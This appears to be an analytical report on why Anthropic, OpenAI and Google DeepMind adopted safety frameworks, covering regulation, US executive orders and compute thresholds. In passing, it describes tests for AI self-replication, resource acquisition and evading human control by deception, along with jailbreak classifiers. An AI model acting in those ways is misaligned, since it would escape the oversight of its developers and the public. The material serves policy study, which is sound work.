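Opposition to writing the frameworks into law is more useful evidence, provided one considers what the bill would add to existing practice. The economists assume that voluntary and compulsory controls cost the same, so a law that only required what a firm already does would cost it nothing extra. A developer that fights such a law presumably values its freedom to change or ignore its framework. Opposition to a bill that goes much further is weaker evidence of that motive.

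Weakening a framework after the threat of regulation has passed is the most distinctive of the five signs, but a company might also drop a framework because a law has become almost certain and there is no point in trying to prevent it. Like any change to a framework, weakening is poor evidence if other pressures changed at the same time.

### Wanting to forestall a law and actually doing so

The claim that a company published a framework to prevent legislation needs different evidence from the claim that the framework reduced the pressure for legislation. A company can try to prevent legislation and fail, or it can reduce the pressure for it without meaning to, which is mostly what the forum critics feared.

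The best evidence of intent is what people wrote when they did not expect the public to read it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Michael Givel that used previously confidential documents from the chemical association and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The early critics of RSPs had only the companies' public documents, which are consistent with several motives.

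To show that the frameworks forestalled binding rules, somebody has to show that their audience became less interested in a law. Experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues show that this can happen. But in two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, announcing that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for a law requiring those changes, depending on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcement alerts people to a problem that needs regulating. An AI company's document about catastrophic bioweapons may well have the same effect, whatever the company intended.

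Some developers asked for regulation, as Amodei did at Bletchley. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which every firm wants as little regulation as possible.

It fits better with a version in which firms differ. A developer that has already paid for its safeguards would like its rivals to pay for safeguards too, and a law modelled on its own framework would require this at little extra cost to the developer. The 1998 paper rules this motive out by assuming identical firms, but Maxwell and colleagues mention other work in which a firm with high standards acts early to shape the rules that follow. A general call for regulation is weak evidence of a developer's motives, since it doesn't commit the developer to any particular bill. A developer gives much better evidence when it supports duties stricter than those it has already accepted, or opposes a law that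 would add little except enforcement.

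## The view that safety advocates inside and around the companies drove the design

In both explanations so far, the companies wrote their frameworks with governments in mind. The third is that the people who wrote them, a fairly small group of staff and advisers who thought AI could cause a catastrophe, would have proposed much the same documents without any prospect of a law. METR's remark that it designed RSPs for safety-concerned labs rather than for policymakers fits this explanation.

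### Where the ideas came from

Amodei credited the Alignment Research Center with suggesting responsible scaling policies in the first place, and Karnofsky helped METR pitch the idea.

METR said a developer should state five things: which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, which protections it was relying on, how it would test for warning signs, what it would do if capabilities advanced beyond what the protections could handle, and how others could check that it was keeping its commitments. The first three frameworks all contain recognisable versions of most of these. The testing schedules are also similar. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic after every fourfold increase.

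Self-replication is the easiest idea to trace. ARC Evals studied whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC Evals early access to test for this ability, and early versions of the model did badly on the tests. Anthropic then made early signs of the same ability one of the triggers for level 3. OpenAI put "autonomous replication and adaptation", ARC Evals' own term, on its list of catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind set its autonomy threshold at a model that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

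Companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for self-replication, so government helped spread the idea. But ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for self-replication months earlier.

The same advisers were talking to governments. METR cited Anthropic's announcement, Senator Wiener's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK's science secretary, to show who had been discussing responsible scaling. Because the advocates were helping to shape the rules and the frameworks at the same time, it is hard to say what they would have designed if no rules had been pending.

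### Effort and authority at Anthropic

Over three months, Amodei spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's framework and his co-founder spent 50%, which together come to about two months of full-time work. Amodei said he wrote several drafts from scratch and devised and proposed the system of safety levels himself. The safety advocates at Anthropic therefore did not have to persuade a reluctant chief executive.

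The policy was also a formal directive of Anthropic's board, which Amodei described as ultimately accountable to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outside experts with no financial stake in the company. The officer responsible for compliance reported to the trust.

Avoiding an expensive law would be worth two months of executives' time, so the effort alone does not rule out pre-emption. The policy's content is better evidence of safety advocates' influence. Amodei said that Anthropic would need research breakthroughs to meet its own level 3 rule on resisting expert attempts to get help with weapons. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have promised something it already knew how to do. But Anthropic could amend the policy later, so an ambitious promise was less of a commitment.

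Amodei advised other companies to turn such promises into product and research requirements, so that missing a deadline would affect whether the company could keep training models and ship products on time. Anthropic's security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

### How a public requirement works inside a company

Karnofsky calls this a "forcing function". Once a company has said publicly that a model with a certain ability is unsafe without certain safeguards, it would be embarrassing to build the model without them. This works even if the promise can be broken, as long as staff know that the leadership wants the safeguards and that anyone who delays them will have to explain why.

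Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's trained refusals. For its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic used classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized these largely because of the policy.

Building good classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and reliable. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. If one department neglected its part, the defence could fail. The policy gave everyone the same stated goal, and the Responsible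 Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025 and wrote a report for its board and the public on why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky has since seen staff hesitate to make changes because they would have to explain them in the next update. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this much resistance to jailbreaks without a policy very similar to its own. He is much less sure that the resistance was worth the effort, since it covers a narrow set of topics and moderate protection on a wider range might have done more good.

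The results for security were mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work faster than it otherwise would have, which Karnofsky thinks was good. Much of the effort went into protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such large files. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that protect against more kinds of attack.

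Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it covered even technically skilled employees who had permission to use the weights, a standard Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded them, and Anthropic probably met that version without the limits on data transfer.

The next level caused more serious trouble because people inside Anthropic generally understood that it would require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models might reach the relevant capabilities within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Staff could pursue long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope for more time.

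A finding that a model had crossed the threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments. A forcing function can therefore distort the tests that are supposed to trigger the safeguards. Karnofsky now thinks a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

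The way the unachievable targets got into the policy supports the view that safety advocates drove the design. Karnofsky says he and METR had worked backwards from what would make the risk low. He already doubted that anybody could protect model weights from states if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he assumed that companies knew what was feasible and would push back. A lawyer preparing for a likely statute, or a lobbyist trying to avert one, would probably not have started from what would make the risk low.

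The 2025 evidence shows that a framework can change a company's behaviour without a law requiring it. It is weaker evidence about why Anthropic adopted one in 2023, because a policy can prove useful for reasons that had little to do with its adoption.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI gave the job to a new team called Preparedness. OpenAI's announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, named Aleksander Madry as the team's head and included "developing and maintaining" a policy on risky models in its mission. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk nine days before the framework came out, Madry (2023) placed his team between two existing ones. Safety Systems dealt with people misusing OpenAI's current products, and Superalignment dealt with future AI systems that might themselves act against people. Preparedness would track how the harm malicious people could do with AI changed over time.

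Madry's team did the technical work, but he said the whole company helped shape the decision-making part of the framework. The framework set up an advisory group, with members from product and research as well as the safety teams, to make recommendations. The chief executive makes the day-to-day decisions and the board can overrule him, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The safety staff therefore had a clear mandate to write and test, but could not veto decisions.

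Some of the design was older than Anthropic's policy. In an update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board had to give its approval before either company could deploy a model above a certain level of capability, but it did not decide whether to train one. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed, and OpenAI planned to use lessons from that review in its new framework. OpenAI said it would not call the framework a responsible scaling policy because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much increase in scale.

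This is decent evidence that OpenAI was already developing its own procedures, but it does not show who inside the company first argued for a framework or who resisted. The departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May 2024 are also weak evidence about who designed the document in 2023. They led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. That suggests safety staff were losing some arguments by then, but a different team was responsible for the framework.

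### Google DeepMind's safety team

The testimony from Google DeepMind is more direct. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that "our small team led the Google-wide strategy in this space". They compared their framework to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and were pleased to have shown that the approach could work at a large technology company as well as a small start-up. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, one of them put the team at between 30 and 50 people, depending on whom one counts.

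The official announcement gives the team a slightly smaller role. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the Frontier Safety Team "coordinated the cross-functional effort" and described the framework as building on the company's research into dangerous capabilities. For the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) named five drafters, including Rohin Shah of the safety team, and nine leaders above them, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Safety researchers were clearly central, but the published credits do not show what each department wanted or what the researchers had to give up.

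The safety advocates may have given up quite a lot. Shah and his colleagues accepted that the first framework contained no commitments, and said this was because the science was at an early stage. They argued that what mattered was whether the work got done, and the company had tested its Gemini 1.5 model for dangerous capabilities. A reader objected that a promise to "formulate a response plan" after a worrying test result was "a baseline of zero".

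If the company ran those tests without a firm public promise, the safety team probably deserves more of the credit than the wording of the framework. That is good evidence for the influence of advocates and a reason to be careful about treating the framework as a forcing function. Still, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, make a claim similar to Karnofsky's. They believe the framework helped Google start work on safeguards well before it needed them, and they give the example of probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. Adding probes to a live product is complicated because it affects many parts of Google's infrastructure.

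Shah has since become less interested in commitments. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview, Shah argues that the safety community should stop chasing them, and that the bigger challenge is getting safety work done inside a company with competing priorities.

### Did the advocates win by pointing to coming rules?

A safety researcher who wants a framework has to persuade colleagues with other priorities, and can conveniently argue that the government is about to ask for one. If that argument worked, the prospect of regulation mattered even if safety advocates wrote the frameworks.

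There is some support for this at OpenAI, which presented its Preparedness team as part of its contribution to the UK summit. The *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), given to a US Senate forum that December, described the work as "one more way" of meeting the July commitments to the White House. Mądry had an obvious reason to stress this in front of senators, but OpenAI had made the same connection in October.

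Google DeepMind took part of its vocabulary from the UK government. A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published four days before the Seoul summit, refers readers to the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* for the idea of "responsible capability scaling". That paper was a guide to what a good company policy might look like. An approach that METR had promoted to companies thus reached Google partly through a government paper, which may have made it easier to defend inside a large firm.

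However, the British guide left companies to judge which of its processes applied to them. Someone at Google still had to choose the capabilities, thresholds and tests, and the safety team had already been researching these. Government attention therefore explains when OpenAI and Google DeepMind published, and perhaps why their managers agreed, better than it explains what they wrote.

The objection is weakest for Anthropic, whose chief executive was a safety advocate and probably began drafting before either the White House commitments or SB 294 became public. But he knew that the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Comparing companies with and without strong safety teams would help, and some companies that had no early framework published one only under the Seoul deadline. However, the three early adopters also had some of the most capable models, so they had more reason than most to expect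 regulators' attention.

### How far to trust the companies' own accounts

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who worked for the developers, and most of them had something to promote. Amodei was recommending Anthropic's approach to governments and competitors. Madry ended his talk by inviting people to join his team, and Shah and Farquhar also advertised vacancies in their summary.

Karnofsky's account is the most informative because he admits so much that went wrong, including his own mistakes, and such admissions are usually more credible than praise. But he was defending a new policy that dropped the old one's implied promise to pause, and his account helps that defence. The success with jailbreaks suggests that such policies are worth having, and the trouble over level 4 suggests why Anthropic had to change this one. He also joined the company's work on the policy about a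 year after it took effect, so he is a better witness to how Anthropic carried it out than to how Amodei and his co-founder drafted it.

Outsiders can check some of the results, for example by trying to jailbreak a public model to test its classifiers. They cannot easily check the most important claim here, that the company would have done less without its framework, and they can see even less of its security. Drafts and internal messages from 2023 would be much better evidence of what persuaded the people who approved the frameworks.

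## Did the 2023 US reporting duties change what developers wrote?

In late 2023, a safety researcher arguing for a framework could have cited one binding federal rule, President Biden's executive order of 30 October. The order came six weeks after Anthropic's policy and seven weeks before OpenAI's framework, so of the two it could have shaped only OpenAI's. It required companies only to send reports to the government, not to adopt safeguards, hold back a dangerous model or write a safety framework.

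### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities.

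Companies had to tell the government about:

- Training: what they were doing or planning, and how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- Red-team results: how the model performed in relevant tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

NIST, the US standards agency, was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication.

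Under this wording, a company that had never tested whether its model could help with bioweapons had no result to send. A company that had tested its model and found something alarming had to describe any measures it had taken in response, but the order did not specify those measures. By contrast, Anthropic had already promised in its policy to pause training if its security was not ready.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

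The order set temporary thresholds for these reporting duties, and Commerce could change them later. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about one-seventeenth of the higher figure. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, but real training runs are less efficient, so a month is more realistic.

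### One survey and an unfinished rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the first demand on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. It was a mandatory survey of companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning such models. In September the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), which would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to within six months.
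2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The bureau kept the 10^26 threshold but moved biological models to a separate survey. It also raised the minimum connection speed for a cluster to be covered and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Its questions could cover a fourth subject, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The proposal attributes this fourth subject to the order, but the order's own list ends with the red-team results.

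The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were above the thresholds, and that the new reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For fifteen companies, that would be about eight weeks of one employee's time at each. This is a small amount of work for a company that trains models on this scale, so a developer had little reason to publish a framework just to avoid the reports, although it might have worried about stricter rules later.

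The duty also applied to few finished products. The bureau wrote that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so for most of the time the order was in force, companies would mainly have had plans and training runs to report.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to respond. The bureau particularly wanted comments on how often companies should report, how it should store such sensitive information, and where the thresholds should be. None of these topics concerned whether a company should have a safety framework. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A month after the deadline, the rule was still only a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence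 Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

Commerce never finished it. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with many of his predecessor's other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The duties had lasted less than fifteen months.

Outsiders cannot see what companies sent in, because the law behind the duty keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. If the survey answers become public, they would show whether a company told the government the same things about its tests as it told the public, and whether OpenAI described its new framework to Commerce a month after publishing it.

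### The dispute over the legal basis

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president make sure US industry can supply the national defence. The act lets the government demand information to study whether industry can do so.

Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, sensors and security software already use AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was developing such models, whether they were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons, which is why Commerce wanted the results of tests on bioweapons and self-replication.

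Critics, many of them Republicans and business groups, thought that this stretched a law about military supply into a way of regulating AI without Congress. Their objection is weaker for the question of how many companies have large clusters, which is close to what the bureau asks in its ordinary industry surveys on topics such as employment, supply chains and research spending. Asking for safety test results every quarter looks more like supervision. Commerce's argument about enemies would also justify questions about almost any product that could be misused in a war. No court settled the matter before Trump revoked the order.

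A court ruling on Commerce's authority would have made little difference to the frameworks, because even Commerce claimed only a power to collect information. If it had won, that power still would not have let it make a company secure its weights or delay a launch, so a developer that expected compulsory federal safeguards in December 2023 had to expect them from Congress.

### Comparing the lists of hazards

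The order could still have influenced the frameworks by specifying which dangers companies should look for. Testing this requires comparing its list of dangers with what companies and the White House had already written.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments about models more powerful than the best ones then available. These included red-teaming the models, protecting unreleased model weights, sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The companies also named the subjects that their red-teaming would give significant attention to.

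| Hazard | White House commitments, July 2023 | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Biological first | Biological in the test reports; chemical, radiological and nuclear too in the definition of a covered model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
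| Cyberattacks | Listed | An example in the early sketch of level 4 | In both the test reports and the definition | A category of its own |
| Tool use and effects on other systems | Listed, including control of physical systems | No separate trigger | In the test reports | No separate category |
| Self-replication and loss of control | Self-replication | Early signs of self-replication trigger level 3 | Self-replication in the test reports; evasion of human control in the definition | Part of a category called model autonomy |
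| Persuasion | Not listed | No separate trigger | Not listed | A category of its own |
| Bias and other harms to society | Listed | Outside the policy's scope | Not in the reporting duties | Outside the framework's scope |

The order's four subjects for test reports match the first four in the July commitments, in the same sequence. The fifth, harms to society such as bias, is missing, but the order dealt with discrimination elsewhere. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly for the rather odd item about tools, so the people who drafted the order probably worked from the commitments, which the White House had obtained three months earlier.

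The reports also match the companies' promises in other ways. Companies had promised to protect their model weights, and the order required them to describe how they were doing so. This would have let the government check some of those promises. The main new requirement was information about training runs.

Researchers were already studying these hazards before the July list and the order. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors including Paul Christiano and people from OpenAI and Anthropic published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities such as cyber-offence, acquiring weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for self-replication earlier still. By the time the White House was collecting promises, researchers at several of the companies and their advisers already agreed on much of the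 list. The order and the frameworks more likely overlap because both drew on this shared thinking than because one copied the other.

OpenAI's framework is the most useful case because OpenAI published it after the order. Its four categories were cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI had already named essentially the same four on 26 October, when it announced its Preparedness team four days before Biden signed the order. It could have learned something about the order in advance, since the leading developers were in regular contact with the White House. If so, it did not follow the order very closely. It made persuasion a main category, although persuasion is on neither government list, and it had no category for tool use, which is on both.

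When the three developers named a government source, they usually cited the July commitments, the British guide or policy proposals in general rather than the order. One small part of a later policy might owe something to the reporting duties. In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protection than level 2. This version took effect four days after the comment period on Commerce's proposal closed, and the promise resembles the kind of report Commerce wanted. But Anthropic had also agreed that summer to give a NIST institute access to its major new models, and a company that does that would naturally tell the government about a dangerous one.

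The order may also have had effects that do not show in the frameworks' wording. A company that knew the government would ask for test results might have run more tests, or run them sooner. It might also have become wary of testing, since it had to report only the tests it had done, although confidentiality made a bad result less damaging. The published frameworks cannot show whether either happened, though internal documents might. Judging by the frameworks, the order probably did not determine which hazards the first three developers chose or what they promised to do about them.

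### The voluntary order of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers for more than the 2023 order did but does not compel them to provide it. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

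| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What brings a model in | Mainly the computation used in training | Its cyber capabilities, on a classified benchmark |
| What the government receives | Information, including the company's own test results | Access to the model itself |
| Hazards | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
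| Safeguards or a framework required | No | No |

The 2026 order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Even so, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that it is a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was, because a government benchmark can measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Such a benchmark is closer to the capability thresholds in the company frameworks, although it is secret and covers only one hazard.

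There is better evidence that companies influenced this order than that they influenced the 2023 one. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies had also sent back changes to a draft of the detailed framework the order called for.

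Their motives are also clearer. While the White House was preparing the order, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The pre-emption view attributes almost the same motive to the developers that wrote the first frameworks. However, the report relies on anonymous sources, and by then the administration had begun to take a direct interest in the companies' releases, so we can't assume that they reasoned the same way in 2023.

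Several commentators doubt that the arrangement is really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto system of involuntary licensing. It noted that within weeks of the order, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's latest model, Fable, over security fears. OpenAI also appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics.

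These events show that the government was willing to put heavy pressure on developers, but they are weaker evidence about the order itself. The Congressional Research Service treats the demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model as a separate approach to compare with the order. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit system would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim, and that courts would quickly block a system that lacked one. A company may still prefer cooperating to spending months in court while its product is unavailable.

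The White House said it had completed the detailed framework by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights are not released. It also reported that one condition for coverage is that a model be "state of the art", which the framework does not clearly define. The final copy also lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed what remained unknown about it. Officials did not let industry representatives scan or photograph it, so developers would find it hard to write their own policies around it from their memory of a meeting.

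In mid-November the order was still the basis of federal policy, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A week earlier, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler had introduced a bill to make the reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model for 30 days before releasing it, a period that could be extended by another 30, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

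The administration still relies on voluntary promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies that had signed a separate White House accord met with the administration on 3 December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

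## Why the rules counted computation and the frameworks tested capabilities

A developer that designed its framework to fit a coming law would probably make it apply to the same models as the law. The 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the first three frameworks set their thresholds by what a model can do. Comparing these thresholds is one of the few ways to check the documents themselves for signs of legal influence.

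### The thresholds side by side

| Document | Date | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | September 2023 | The model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks related to self-replication |
| US executive order | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
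| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | More than 10^25 FLOP in training, which creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| OpenAI's framework | December 2023 | For a "high" rating on weapons, for example, the model enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known type of threat |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | For example, the model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or fully automates opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations |
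| SB 1047, as passed | August 2024 | More than 10^26 operations in training, at a cost of more than $100 million |

Anthropic's choice of threshold reveals little, because it published before any of these rules included a number it could have copied. OpenAI is a better test because it published after both the US order and the EU agreement, and it tied none of its safeguards to 10^25 or 10^26. Google DeepMind didn't either, although SB 1047 was also pending when it published.

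However, the rules were also aimed at dangerous capabilities. The US order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defined its covered models by dangerous capabilities and used compute only as a stopgap. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce decided which models had that potential, the order presumed that a model did if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a sufficiently large cluster.

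The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes two ways a general-purpose model can fall into the systemic-risk category. Either evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the European Commission decides that it does. The 10^25 computation threshold creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a clear cutoff and the rest of the definition is vague.

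Regulators and developers also had different problems to solve. A regulator has to choose which developers to deal with before it knows much about their models, while a developer knows which models it is building and has to decide what to do with them. A developer could therefore prepare carefully for a law and still not need the law's compute threshold in its own framework.

The mismatch is therefore only weak evidence that the law didn't influence the frameworks. It is stronger evidence against the narrower idea that the companies wrote them as compliance documents, which would normally start by establishing which products the rule covers.

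### How the developers used compute

The frameworks did use compute to decide when to run tests. Anthropic expected serious tests to take a long time, so it needed a rule for how much a model could grow between them.

All three developers measured this growth in effective compute, which rises with better algorithms as well as more raw compute. If a developer doubles the raw compute for its next model and also finds a training method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

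Effective compute cannot be measured directly, so Anthropic planned to infer it from how a model's abilities grew, for example how well the model predicted text it had not seen. Google DeepMind defined it as a single measure combining model size, amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute. It relied on scaling laws, the fairly regular relationships that researchers have found between the scale of training and a model's prediction errors.

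OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase. Google DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the approximation that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If a developer multiplies both by 2.45, compute grows about sixfold. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would test each time its models doubled in size, and OpenAI each time its models grew by about 40%.

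These intervals only make sense alongside the safety margins. Anthropic's sixfold margin was larger than its fourfold interval, which left some slack. Google DeepMind's interval and margin were both sixfold, so a model just below its trigger could reach the dangerous level as the next test came due. OpenAI gave no fixed margin and relied on forecasts instead. Its limits on deployment and development applied when a model reached a given rating or when OpenAI expected it to.

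None of the three rules in the table measures effective compute, so the developers can't have taken this part of their design from the rules. It seems to have come from people who trained models and worried about passing a limit partway through a training run.

### A worked example

Consider a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. This is a realistic amount of data, since Caputo puts the figure for leading models at around 15 trillion. Its training compute is roughly

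6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold, so the EU would presume the model poses systemic risk. But it is only 38% of 10^26, so the model falls below the US order's threshold and outside SB 1047, whatever it cost to train. To reach 10^26, the developer would need about 60% more parameters and 60% more data, or roughly 660 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens.

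None of these figures would change if tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's policy, that result would put the model at level 3 regardless of its size.

Suppose that each developer has just tested a model at 10^25 FLOP and is working towards 10^26. The table shows how many tests each developer's compute interval would require on the way. The last column gives the number if algorithms also become four times as efficient over the same period, so that effective compute grows fortyfold instead of tenfold.

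| Developer | Interval | Tests if algorithms stay the same | Tests if algorithms become four times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2x | 3 (at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25) | 5 |
| Anthropic | 4x | 1 (at 4 × 10^25) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 6x | 1 (at 6 × 10^25) | 2 |

If algorithms had stayed the same, the 405-billion-parameter model would have fallen just short of the point at which Anthropic's next test was due, and well short of Google DeepMind's. Only OpenAI's interval would have required a test by then. The EU presumption would have applied from the start of the range.

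Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months, mainly to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and in the tools around it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer would take about 20 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, enough time for six quarterly tests. The three-month schedule would therefore lead to far more testing than the compute interval.

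The compute interval matters more within a single training run. A developer with a large enough cluster could go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about a month, before the next quarterly test was due. Anthropic promised to test during such a run, but a partly trained model is hard to assess because it has not yet been fine-tuned and its performance may not rise in step with compute. Anthropic therefore also promised to do some fine-tuning before these tests.

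### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at GovAI, made the most careful case for compute thresholds, without claiming that compute measures danger well. Models trained with more compute generally predict their training data better, models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Because each step is only a tendency, compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

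The argument for counting computation was that regulators need something they can measure early and cheaply. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The developer also can't easily evade the rules by using less compute, because the same methods would then normally produce a weaker model.

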